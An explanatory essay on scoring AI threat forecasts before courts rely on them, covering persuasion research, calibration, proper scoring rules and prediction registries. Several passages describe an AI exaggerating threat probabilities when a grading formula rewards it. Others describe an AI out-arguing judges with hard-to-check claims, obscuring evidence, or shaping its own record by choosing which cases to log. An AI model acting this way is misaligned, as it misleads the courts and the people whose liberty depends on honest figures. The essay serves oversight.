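# Scoring the Track Record of AI Threat Probabilities Before Courts Rely on Them

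## Why a court would ask for an AI's forecasting record

A forecasting record lists the probabilities a forecaster has stated alongside what happened afterwards. Weather services have kept such records for decades, so a farmer can rely on a forecast of a 70% chance of rain without knowing any meteorology. Courts may one day want similar records from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Suppose an AI system is used to detect and prevent serious harm, for example by monitoring laboratories, bank transfers or computer networks. Such a *prevention AI* cannot restrict people on its own. It must apply to an *adjudicator* (a judge, court or tribunal) for an *order*, which might halt a project, freeze an account or detain someone.

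The AI supports its request with a *threat probability*, the chance that a defined harm will occur within a stated time if the adjudicator makes no order. It will usually give reasons too, but the adjudicator is poorly placed to assess them. The AI may have gone through ten million messages, while the adjudicator has a forty-page summary that the AI wrote. The AI may also argue better than anyone else present.

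In a hypothetical case, an AI reports 1,000 projects to a tribunal each year, of which 900 have a true 1% chance of causing harm and 100 have a true 20% chance. The tribunal halts any project whose reported threat probability is 15% or more, and a halt cuts the chance of harm to 2%. If the tribunal halted nothing, about 9 of the 900 and 20 of the 100 would cause harm each year, or 29 in total. If the AI reports the true chances, the tribunal halts the riskier 100, and the expected number of harms falls to 11. However, about 80 of the halted projects would have caused no harm if allowed to continue. The tribunal depends on the AI's figures because it cannot tell on its own which projects carry the 20% risk.

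### Why a good argument is weak evidence

A convincing case for halting a project is informative only to the extent that the AI could not have made an equally convincing case against a safe one. A project picked at random from the thousand has a 10% chance of being risky. If the AI can argue convincingly for halting all 100 risky projects and half of the 900 safe ones, a convincing argument raises that chance to only 18% (100 out of 550). The project's chance of causing harm is then about 4.5%, well under the tribunal's threshold. If the AI can argue convincingly for halting every project, the tribunal learns nothing from the argument.

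Current AI systems argue very well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. It is a preprint, first posted in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Each participant talked with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional fundraisers. In three of the experiments, the conversation was about a British policy question and typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants rated their attitude from 0 to 100 before and after it.

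Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes by 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. The debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses, fell 6.0 points short of the AI. After coaching that included practice against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. The fundraisers fell 5.9 points short. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over the control group, while fundraisers from a firm that had collected for that charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

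The reason for the gap matters more to a court than its size. The AI's messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

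Judges differ from online survey participants in that they have more than 14 minutes and must usually give reasons. The 2026 preprint also lists courtrooms among the settings where face-to-face contact might change the result. The effect fades too, having dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, but that would be too late for someone whose laboratory a court closed on the day of the hearing. And a written application full of facts that the reader has no time to check is close to the conditions in which the AI did best.

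The traditional remedy is to let an opponent argue back. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. After an exchange with a single AI advocate, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, their accuracy barely changed, going from 51% to 49%. After two AIs had argued opposite sides, it rose from 41% to 58%, though people still chose wrongly about four times in ten. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), summarizing earlier experiments, adds that when people chose wrongly after hearing a single advocate, it was often because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. A judge deciding an urgent request for an order may well hear from only one advocate, who also holds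 the evidence.

Past accuracy is a separate check because it depends on what actually happened. Suppose the AI once gave a 20% probability of harm to each of a hundred projects, no one halted them, and twenty ended in harm. Nothing in the AI's brief can change that count, and the judge can understand it without knowing the biology. A track record consists of *resolved cases*, which are past cases where people know whether the predicted harm occurred. Although the record cannot show that the AI's current reasoning is sound, it does show how accurate the AI's probabilities have been so far, which skillful argument tends to hide.

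### Calibration and discrimination

Counting how often a forecaster was right is a misleading way to summarise a record when the harm is rare. In *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. For the tribunal's projects, the *base rate*, the share of comparable cases in which the harm occurs, is 2.9%, so a forecaster who always answers "no harm" is right about 97% of the time. A forecaster who correctly picks out the 100 risky projects and answers "harm" only for those is more useful but is right only about 91% of the time, since 80 of the 100 turn out fine.

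Two other properties describe a record better. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match how often harm occurs. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the cases it gives a 20% probability end in harm. *Discrimination* is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to cases that end in harm than to cases that do not. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case that ended in harm than to a randomly chosen case that did not, counting a tie as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

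A forecaster can have either property without the other. Here are three AIs reporting the same thousand projects:

| What the AI states | Calibrated? | AUC | Projects halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for the 900, 20% for the 100 | Yes | 0.80 | 100 |
| 2.9% for every project | Yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| 20% for the 900, 80% for the 100 | No | 0.80 | 1,000 |

The AI that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the tribunal decide which projects to halt. Over a year, 2.9% of its cases end in harm, exactly as stated, and the tribunal halts nothing. The AI that overstates ranks the projects as well as possible, but the tribunal takes its figures at face value and halts every project, including about 891 low-risk ones that would have caused no harm. Once enough resolved cases show that its "80%" means 20% and its "20%" means 1%, the tribunal can correct for the overstatement.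 No correction can make the first AI's figures informative, because it gives every project the same number. The table also shows that the highest possible AUC here is 0.80, because even an AI that states every project's true chance of harm can't predict which of the risky projects will cause it.

A system designed to put safety first is likely to overstate threats. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) reports simulations of a guardrail that rates each action using the most pessimistic theory it still treats as plausible. The guardrail tended to overestimate the probability of harm, although at less cautious settings it usually underestimated the probability for actions that really were dangerous. Overestimating may be sensible when the only result is that a machine doesn't act, but a court weighing a person's liberty against the estimate needs to know how much too high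 it could be.

### What a scoreable prediction contains

A probability can be included in a forecasting record only if someone can later score it against what happened. For example, an AI might state: "If the tribunal makes no order, there is a 20% chance that this laboratory will release a listed pathogen outside its building before 31 December 2027, as determined by the national health inspectorate." This forecast specifies the harm, the deadline, the condition and the body that decides whether the harm happened. "This project poses a grave and growing danger" and "there is a 20% risk from this project" can't be scored because they specify neither the harm nor the deadline.

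A forecast can be misjudged when people score it against a different harm from the one it was about, as has happened with VioGén in Spain. Police there use the system to rate the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner, and it has logged nearly three million assessments since 2007. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that a judicial review of 98 killings found VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at negligible or low risk. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) sets the same 55 against a total of 247 women murdered after a police assessment. Both figures are terrible, but neither measures calibration. The ratings concerned repeat abuse, not murder, and they were labels without probabilities. To judge them, one would need to know how many women received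 a low rating and how many of those came to harm.

A warning or reassurance without a deadline can never quite be proved wrong. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review flagged a ChatGPT user who was describing gun violence. Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case fell short of their threshold of "credible and imminent" risk and banned the account without telling the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI may have misjudged the case, as many Canadians concluded, but nobody can score its judgement because "imminent" has no date attached. A stated 5% chance of an attack within a year would have been recorded as a 5% forecast of an event that happened.

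The condition "if no order is made" matters because the order is supposed to change the outcome. If an AI gives a 20% probability of harm, a court orders a halt and no harm follows, the forecast has not been shown wrong, and it is hard to know how to score it. Someone other than the AI should decide whether the harm occurred, using a test fixed beforehand. Even official data can mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that studies of risk scores often count a new arrest or conviction as the outcome, though many crimes go unreported and arrests depend partly on police resources. They put more trust in outcomes the court can observe directly, such as failure to appear.

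### The nearest existing practices

No court is publicly known to receive threat probabilities from an autonomous prevention AI, but judges in the United States do see simpler predictions. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, combines nine factors to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. Reviews cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the AUC of such pretrial tools between 0.64 and 0.73, and find that few validation studies of risk tools report calibration. In the first randomised field trial, judges who saw the scores followed the recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see them. These tools do not generate arguments for their scores, so the trial provides little evidence about a system that can.

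Experts who use structured tools for assessing extremist violence have given evidence to Australian courts deciding whether to restrict convicted terrorists after their sentences. VioGén is closer to the prevention AI in one respect, because its risk level can lead the police to request a restrictive order. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that officers send the score to the prosecutors and judges handling the case. An audit that Sanz Gallardo cites found that officers left the system's rating unchanged in 95% of assessments, so human review may add little before the score reaches court.

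The proposal most similar to the tribunal is the "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would estimate the probability that an action leads to harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a set threshold, much as the tribunal does at 15%. However, it would block the actions of another AI, and no judge would take part.

AI companies already handle the detection half of the arrangement. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems flag possible violence, trained staff review the flags, and the company contacts the police when the risk looks imminent and credible. Anthropic has a similar process. Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a ‘diary’* describes a case in which Anthropic's systems flagged an entry, a human reviewer judged the threat credible and told the police, and prosecutors charged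 the writer with making a written threat. The charge does not show whether the forecast was right, because it concerns what she wrote and not whether she would have acted on it.

TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori* reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on these referrals in early 2027. Unless that report includes a probability and an outcome for each referral, outsiders won't be able to tell how often the company was right to contact the police.

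## How proper scoring rules grade a stated probability

Once a record pairs each stated probability with what happened, a court needs a formula to turn the pairs into a grade. The choice of formula matters because a forecaster who knows it can work out which statements will score well. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, warned in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that weather forecasters might end up "playing the system" by stating whatever suited the grading scheme instead of what they expected. The score he proposed in that paper is still the best known.

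A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating its true belief. This holds only if the forecast does not affect the outcome, and a forecast that leads a court to halt a project does affect it. For now, suppose the tribunal lets all 1,000 projects run, so every outcome can be observed.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let x be the stated probability and y the outcome, which is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not. The two most common proper scores are:

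Brier score = (x − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln x if the harm occurs, −ln(1 − x) if it does not

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both penalties, so lower is better, and a forecaster's score is the average over all cases. If an AI states 20% and the harm occurs, its Brier penalty is 0.64 and its logarithmic penalty is 1.61. If the harm doesn't occur, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.22. Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its figures are twice as large as these. Some published scores still use that scale.

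The proof that the Brier score is proper takes a few lines. Suppose the AI believes the chance of harm is p and is deciding what x to state. It expects a penalty of (1 − x)² with probability p and x² with probability 1 − p. Multiplying out and rearranging gives:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on x, so the AI's stated probability cannot change it. The term before it is zero when x = p and positive otherwise, so the AI minimizes its expected penalty only by stating the probability it believes. If the AI believes a project has a 20% chance of harm, stating 20% gives an expected penalty of 0.16. Stating 60% raises it to 0.32, and stating 0% raises it to 0.20. In each case, the extra penalty is the square of the difference between the stated and believed probabilities.

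The logarithmic score has the same property. The expected penalty is −p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and its slope, −p/x + (1 − p)/(1 − x), is zero only at x = p.

The proof shows that an AI expects its best score when it reports the probability it believes, even if that belief is wrong. An AI that mistakenly believes a safe project is dangerous will say so, and its score will suffer only as outcomes come in. The proof also doesn't cover an AI that cares more about something else, such as winning the order, than about its score.

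### Formulas that reward exaggeration

The most natural-looking alternative is to use the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) shows that this absolute error is not proper. Its expected value is p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, or p + (1 − 2p)x, which is a straight line in x, so stating either 0% or 100% always gives the lowest expected penalty. An AI that believes a project has a 20% chance of causing harm should state 0%, for an expected penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.32. If it believes the chance is 70%, it should state 100%. In the tribunal's case, this formula would lead the AI to report 0% for every project, so the tribunal would halt none of them.

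A court is more likely to worry about formulas that push threat estimates upwards, but it could adopt one with good intentions. Suppose it decides that missed harms are much worse than false alarms and therefore multiplies the Brier penalty by six whenever harm occurs. If the AI believes the probability of harm is p and states x, its expected penalty is 6p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is lowest at x = 6p/(1 + 5p). The AI does best by stating 60% for a 20% risk and 5.7% for a 1% risk. In the first case, overstating the risk cuts its expected penalty from 0.80 to 0.48. A formula meant to reflect the seriousness of missed harms therefore rewards the AI for exaggerating their probability.

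At the extreme, a review grades only the cases that ended in harm, and a forecaster then scores best by always stating 100%. Inquiries after a disaster tend to work this way. The Spanish judicial review of 98 killings, for instance, contained no case in which a high VioGén rating could have been a false alarm.

### Splitting the Brier score

An average Brier score combines several things a court would want to know separately. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts. The derivation reuses the algebra above.

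Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. Take a group in which the AI stated x and harm occurred in a fraction f of the cases. By the same rearrangement as before, the average Brier penalty in the group is (x − f)² + f(1 − f). The average of (x − f)² over all cases is the *calibration error*. The average of f(1 − f) is what remains even if the AI states the right frequency for each group. If b is the base rate over all cases, that remainder equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)². So:

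Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

*Resolution*, the average of (f − b)², measures discrimination and is large when the groups have very different rates of harm. *Base-rate uncertainty*, b(1 − b), depends only on how common the harm is, so it is the same for every forecaster facing the same cases.

Now suppose the tribunal's year turns out exactly as expected, with 9 harms among the 900 low-risk projects and 20 among the 100 risky ones. The base-rate uncertainty is then 0.029 × 0.971, or 0.02816. Three AIs would score as follows:

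| What the AI states | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for the 900, 20% for the 100 | 0 | 0.00325 | 0.02816 | 0.02491 |
| 2.9% for every project | 0 | 0 | 0.02816 | 0.02816 |
| 5% for the 900, 60% for the 100 | 0.01744 | 0.00325 | 0.02816 | 0.04235 |

The overstating AI's score is the average of its squared errors. Among the 900, the 9 harms add 0.95² each and the 891 others add 0.05² each, for a total of 10.35. Among the 100, the 20 harms add 0.4² each and the 80 others add 0.6² each, for a total of 32. The two totals sum to 42.35, and dividing by 1,000 gives a score of 0.04235.

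The overstating AI has the worst score in the table, worse than the AI that cannot distinguish between projects, yet its resolution is as good as the honest AI's. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets calibration error as the improvement in the score when each stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed for it, and resolution as how far those corrected forecasts beat the base rate. If the tribunal reads the overstating AI's "60%" as 20% and its "5%" as 1%, the score falls from 0.04235 to 0.02491. The AI that always states 2.9% gains nothing from such a correction. Zhu and Ebert note in their guidance on weather forecasts that this kind of correction cannot improve resolution.

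If the AI states hundreds of different probabilities, someone has to group them to calculate the split, and the results depend on where the group boundaries fall. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) quote a warning that analysts can distort the results through their choice of boundaries, on purpose or not. They recommend an algorithm that forms the groups itself, merging neighbouring forecasts wherever the higher forecast had the lower rate of harm.

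The other weakness arises with mixed caseloads. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, worked with a US intelligence forecasting contest whose questions ranged from elections to disease outbreaks, and they point out that a base rate across such different questions means little. A prevention AI that monitors both banks and laboratories would have the same problem. It could gain a good deal of resolution merely by assigning higher probabilities to fraud than to escaped pathogens, even though the judge already knew that fraud is more common. Scoring each kind of case separately avoids this.

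### Skill against a baseline

When harm is rare, even an uninformed forecaster gets a low Brier score, just as it gets most yes-or-no answers right, so a score of 0.0249 is not necessarily good. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, caution that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of cases. An AI developer who advertises a low Brier score tells the court very little unless the developer also reports what a simple baseline would have scored.

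A *skill score* makes that comparison:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 100%, and one that only matches the baseline has 0%. With the base rate as the baseline, the honest AI's skill is 11.5% and the overstating AI's is −50%. In Brier's worked example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 against 0.42 for the base rate, a skill of about 55%. The honest AI's skill is much lower, but it is the best possible for an AI that knows only each project's true chance of harm, as is its AUC of 0.80.

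The base rate is also an easy baseline to beat. Siegert argues for comparing forecasts with whatever the user would rely on without them, and a tribunal would presumably rely on more than a single number. Suppose a simple checklist flags all 100 risky projects along with 200 safe ones. Forecasting the flagged group's average risk of 7.3% for each of its 300 projects, and 1% for each of the others, scores 0.0273. The honest AI's skill against that baseline is 8.8%, which better represents what the tribunal gains from having the AI.

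Skill scores are suitable for describing a forecaster's record, but not for rewarding the forecaster. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although Murphy showed that for the Brier score the benefit of gaming them shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

### When a nearly impossible event happens

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an AI gives an event a 1% chance and it happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98. If the AI had said one in a million, the penalty would have been just under 1, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes between thinking an event unlikely and practically ruling it out. The logarithmic penalty triples between the same two forecasts, from 4.6 to 13.8. It has no upper limit and is infinite if the AI said 0%.

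The difference can change which AI looks better. Suppose an AI rates the risky projects correctly but gives each of the 900 low-risk projects a 0.01% chance of harm when the true chance is 1%. Its Brier score is 0.0250, almost the same as the honest AI's 0.0249 and much better than the 0.0282 for always stating the base rate. On the logarithmic score, it comes last with 0.133, behind the base rate at 0.131 and the honest AI at 0.100. More than half of its total logarithmic penalty comes from the nine harms to which it had given a 0.01% chance.

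The right score depends on how the court uses the probabilities. With a 15% threshold, the tribunal would have left those 900 projects alone whether the stated probability was 0.01% or 1%. But the hundredfold error matters a great deal if an inspector cancels a visit because of a 0.01% figure when 1% would have justified going. The logarithmic score is better when someone will rely on an AI's assurance that a risk is low.

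The drawback of the logarithmic score is that one mistake can outweigh the rest of a record. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. A model from the Korean Space Weather Agency had a Brier score of 0.184, slightly better than the 0.193 of a model from Trinity College Dublin. But the Korean model's logarithmic score was infinite, because at least once it had given zero probability to what then happened. Some theorists find such a penalty unacceptable. A court that wants to use the logarithmic score could refuse to accept probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, since no honest forecaster of human conduct should state them.

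### Errors near the threshold

The tribunal acts only on whether a figure is above or below 15%, and neither average score gives special weight to that threshold. An AI that correctly says 1% for the 900 projects but says 14% for the 100 risky ones has a Brier score of 0.0253, and its skill drops only from 11.5% to 10.3%. But a tribunal relying on these figures would halt nothing, and expected harms would be 29 a year instead of 11. The AI that says 5% and 60% has a far worse Brier score, but its figures would lead the tribunal to halt exactly the right 100 projects.

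A *threshold-specific score* counts only the errors that matter for a given decision. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a version with these penalties, where t is the threshold:

- 2t if the forecast is above t and no harm occurs
- 2(1 − t) if the forecast is below t and harm occurs
- nothing if the forecast is on the correct side of t

(A forecast of exactly t gets a fixed penalty of 2t(1 − t).) At a threshold of 15%, the penalty is 0.30 for a false alarm and 1.70 for a missed harm, a ratio of about 5.7 to one. The ratio follows from the threshold. Leaving aside the 2% risk that remains after a halt, a court should choose 15% if it thinks a missed harm is 5.7 times as bad as a needless halt. The court that multiplied the Brier penalty by six was trying to express much the same judgement, and this rule lets it do so without giving the AI a reason to exaggerate.

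The average threshold-specific scores for the four AIs are:

| What the AI states | Brier score | At 3% | At 15% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 20% | 0.0249 | 0.0223 | 0.0393 | 0.0290 |
| 2.9% for every project | 0.0282 | 0.0563 | 0.0493 | 0.0290 |
| 5% and 60% | 0.0424 | 0.0583 | 0.0393 | 0.0890 |
| 1% and 14% | 0.0253 | 0.0223 | 0.0493 | 0.0290 |

At a 15% threshold, the overstating AI ties with the honest one, and the AI that says 14% does no better than the one that uses only the base rate. At a 50% threshold, the overstating AI does very badly, because it would lead a court to halt 80 harmless projects on the ground that harm was more likely than not.

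A *Murphy curve* plots this score at every threshold from 0% to 100%. The area under the curve is the Brier score, so the curve shows how much each threshold contributes to it. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, the first forecaster is at least as good on every proper score. But the curves often cross. In the solar flare data, the Dublin model did better than the Korean one at thresholds up to about 30% and worse above 50%. A user who acts when the probability reaches 15% should have preferred the Dublin model, even though its Brier score was worse.

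Something similar happened with forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2024) scored each forecast by the need that would have gone unmet if a limited stock of medical supplies had been divided according to it. The ranking could differ substantially from that of a standard accuracy score. The method makes a proper score out of any decision by finding the action that would be best if the forecast were right, then scoring the forecast by the loss that action would have caused. The paper limits the method to actions that do not change the outcome being forecast, such as supplying hospital beds, which excludes a halt because it would change the outcome.

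A threshold-specific score should not replace the others, because it treats 16% and 99% the same. An AI graded only at 15% could report every project above that line as a near certainty without penalty. This would mislead a judge who also uses the figure to decide how long a halt should last or whether to detain someone. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation for the scoringrules software package, explains that essentially every proper score for yes-or-no events is a weighted sum of threshold-specific scores. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the logarithmic score puts more weight near 0% and 100%. A court could put most of the weight around 15% and a little everywhere else, and the honest report would still be the only one with the best expected score.

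### Separating the evidence from the base rate

Forensic scientists already use a relative of the logarithmic score to test systems that produce evidence for courts. A voice comparison system, for example, compares a recording of a threatening call with a sample of a suspect's speech. It does not output the probability that the suspect made the call. It outputs a *likelihood ratio* (LR), which is how many times more probable the observed similarity is if the two voices belong to the same person than if they belong to different people. The court combines this with everything else it knows:

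Odds after the evidence = LR × odds before the evidence

The odds before the evidence might depend on an alibi or on how many people had the victim's number, and a voice expert has no special knowledge of either.

Examiners test such a system by running it on pairs of recordings for which they know the answer and calculating the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr. Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez proposed this measure in 2006 for speaker recognition.

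Cllr = ½ × (average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs)

If the odds before the evidence are even, an LR of 4 means a 4/5 probability that the speakers are the same. If they are the same, the logarithmic penalty for stating 4/5 is log₂(1 + 1/4). So Cllr is the logarithmic score for someone who starts from even odds, with the same-speaker and different-speaker pairs each given half the weight. A perfect system scores 0. A system that always outputs an LR of 1, which favors neither side, scores 1, so a system that scores above 1 is worse than no evidence.

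The tribunal could use the same formula with "caused harm" and "caused no harm" in place of the two kinds of pair. The base rate of 2.9% corresponds to odds of about 1 to 33. An honest report of 20% then implies an LR of 8.4, and a report of 1% implies 0.34, which is evidence that the project is safer than average. The honest AI's Cllr is 0.69. If the overstating AI starts from the same base rate, its 60% implies an LR of 50 and its 5% implies 1.8. Both are above 1, so it is claiming evidence of danger in all thousand projects. Its Cllr is 1.02, slightly worse than the 1 it would get by providing no evidence. Correcting its figures would lower its Cllr to 0.69, so the other 0.33 is calibration error. Forensic examiners also report this split.

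Separating the base rate from the likelihood ratio (LR) lets the tribunal see which part of a threat probability to question. Evidence with an LR of 8.4 turns a base rate of 10% into a probability of 48%, but turns a base rate of 0.1% into less than 1%. An AI that states only "20%" may have strong evidence about this laboratory, or it may have weak evidence and overestimate how dangerous laboratories are in general. If it also had to state its base rate, the other side could challenge that figure with ordinary statistics, without following the AI's analysis of the laboratory.

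Forensic examiners can record a few hundred volunteers and know the right answer for every pair of voices. The tribunal can't do the same because nobody can produce real threats on demand, and half of its Cllr for a whole year would be calculated from 29 projects.

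## Registering predictions before the outcome is known

A scoring rule applies only to the predictions that someone submits. Anyone who draws up the list after learning the outcomes can leave out the misses and get an excellent score, even if the score is calculated correctly. A *registry* guards against this. It is a dated, complete and unalterable list of predictions made before anyone knew their outcomes. The tribunal's registry would hold at least one entry a year for each of the 1,000 projects.

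### What an entry contains

An entry for the laboratory in the earlier example might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number | 412 |
| Claim | If the tribunal makes no order, this laboratory will release a listed pathogen outside its building |
| Probability | 20%, from a base rate of 2.9% |
| Deadline | 31 December 2027 |
| Evidence cut-off | Noon on 4 January 2027 |
| Model version | The exact model, its instructions, tools and data sources |
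| Order requested | Halt for six months |
| Who rules on the outcome | National health inspectorate |

The evidence cut-off matters because forecasting gets easier as the event approaches. If a laboratory alarm goes off on a Monday in November, a 90% forecast on Tuesday will score better than the 20% forecast from January, but it is much less useful. For the same reason, the AI should forecast on fixed dates. It might have to file a figure for every project on the first working day of each quarter. The registry locks each entry on arrival, whether or not the AI later applies for an order. Recording the order requested lets later readers see which outcomes the tribunal may have changed.

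### Predictions that never reach court

The tribunal hears only about projects that the AI wants to halt. Suppose the registry listed only those projects, and the tribunal again let every project run. The honest AI would have 100 entries, all at 20%, of which 20 end in harm. Its Brier score would be 0.16, the same as a forecaster would get by stating the base rate for that group. Its skill would be zero and its AUC 0.5. The registry would need to include the other 900 projects to show that the AI can tell risky projects from safe ones.

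The record would also omit the nine harms among the 900 projects, so an AI that had given those projects a 0.01% chance of harm would look identical to one that had correctly said 1%. Once the tribunal starts halting projects, most of the outcomes unaffected by its orders come from projects it never hears about.

The list of cases should therefore come from a source other than the AI. If a licensing office has a list of the 1,000 projects, a clerk can check that each one has an entry. No such list exists for an AI that reads bank transfers or messages. The registry could require an entry for every person or account on which the AI opens a file, though an AI that decides which files to open still has some control over its record.

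### Keeping the first figure

An AI should revise its estimate when it learns something new, so the registry adds each revision as a dated line under the original entry and leaves the first figure in place. Suppose the AI puts the chance of the pathogen escaping from the laboratory at 5% in January, 20% in June and 90% in November, and the pathogen escapes in December. The Brier penalties for the three figures are 0.90, 0.64 and 0.01. All three are legitimate forecasts, so the registry's rules must state beforehand which one counts. A court would probably care most about the figure in force when the AI applied for an order, because the judge would have acted on that one. For cases that never reach court, the registry could use the first figure or average the penalty over every day the case was open. Averaging rewards the AI for revising early.

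A registry can easily fail to preserve its original probabilities by accident. World Monitor publishes AI-generated forecasts about geopolitics and the economy. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, its founder, Habib (2026), wrote that scored forecasts would always keep their original probabilities, and in July he published results for 32 of them. In October he added a notice that an audit had found errors: the scoring software had sometimes used a later probability than the one first published, counted some forecasts more than once, and recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them. He now calls the figures unreliable. Nothing on the page suggests that anyone meant to deceive, and few companies publish such corrections. But a court that consulted the scorecard in August would have relied on forecasts scored in a way that broke the registry's own rule.

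### Who decides what happened

The body that rules on an outcome should be independent of both the AI and the agency that runs it. Ideally, it should rule without knowing the AI's probability, since an inspector who knows the AI put the chance of a leak at 90% may search harder for one.

A Canadian intelligence unit has shown that this kind of record can be kept for security forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, graded forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts' finished reports used phrases such as "very unlikely", but the internal versions also gave a number, which for that phrase was 1 out of 10. Two experts from outside the unit determined what had happened. As a reliability check, both coded the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

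The analysts did well. Their Brier score was 0.074, against a base-rate uncertainty of 0.240, which is a skill of about 69%. Their AUC was 0.94. Most of their calibration error came from underconfidence, meaning that their probabilities were closer to 50% than they should have been. The score covers well under half of the judgements in the reports, however:

| Judgements remaining | Number |
|---|---|
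| All judgements in the reports | 3,881 |
| Forecasts without an "if" | 2,315 |
| Those with a numerical probability | 1,943 |
| Those with a clear outcome | 1,562 |
| Those left after removing team forecasts and incomplete data | 1,514 |

If a forecast appeared twice in a report, Mandel and Barnes counted only the first appearance. They also excluded about one in five numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, usually because the wording was too loose. To test whether this had improved the analysts' score, they added the ambiguous cases back with partial outcomes of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and the Brier score worsened to 0.090. In a separate check, they treated forecasts without numbers as 50%, and the score worsened to 0.097. The exclusions therefore helped somewhat but do not explain the good result.

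The study also excluded the 15% of judgements that took the form "if X happens, then Y is likely". This exclusion is a bigger problem for the tribunal, because a prevention AI's forecasts all state what will happen if the tribunal makes no order. The analysts also wrote their own questions, and the base-rate uncertainty implies that the predicted events happened either about 40% or about 60% of the time, compared with 2.9% for the tribunal. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warned that comparing the results with those of earlier studies of political experts was like comparing apples with oranges. Mandel explains in Policy Options that Barnes directed the division whose forecasts he helped to grade, although he did not code the outcomes.

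Barnes had taken the unusual step of tracking outcomes for quality control before the two men met. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know how accurate they are.

### Counting disputed and void cases

A case is *void* if nobody can fairly say whether the predicted harm occurred. World Monitor's withdrawn scorecard listed 92 of 124 closed entries as void, mostly because the criteria were too vague to judge. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a larger follow-up, reports that only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts could be coded.

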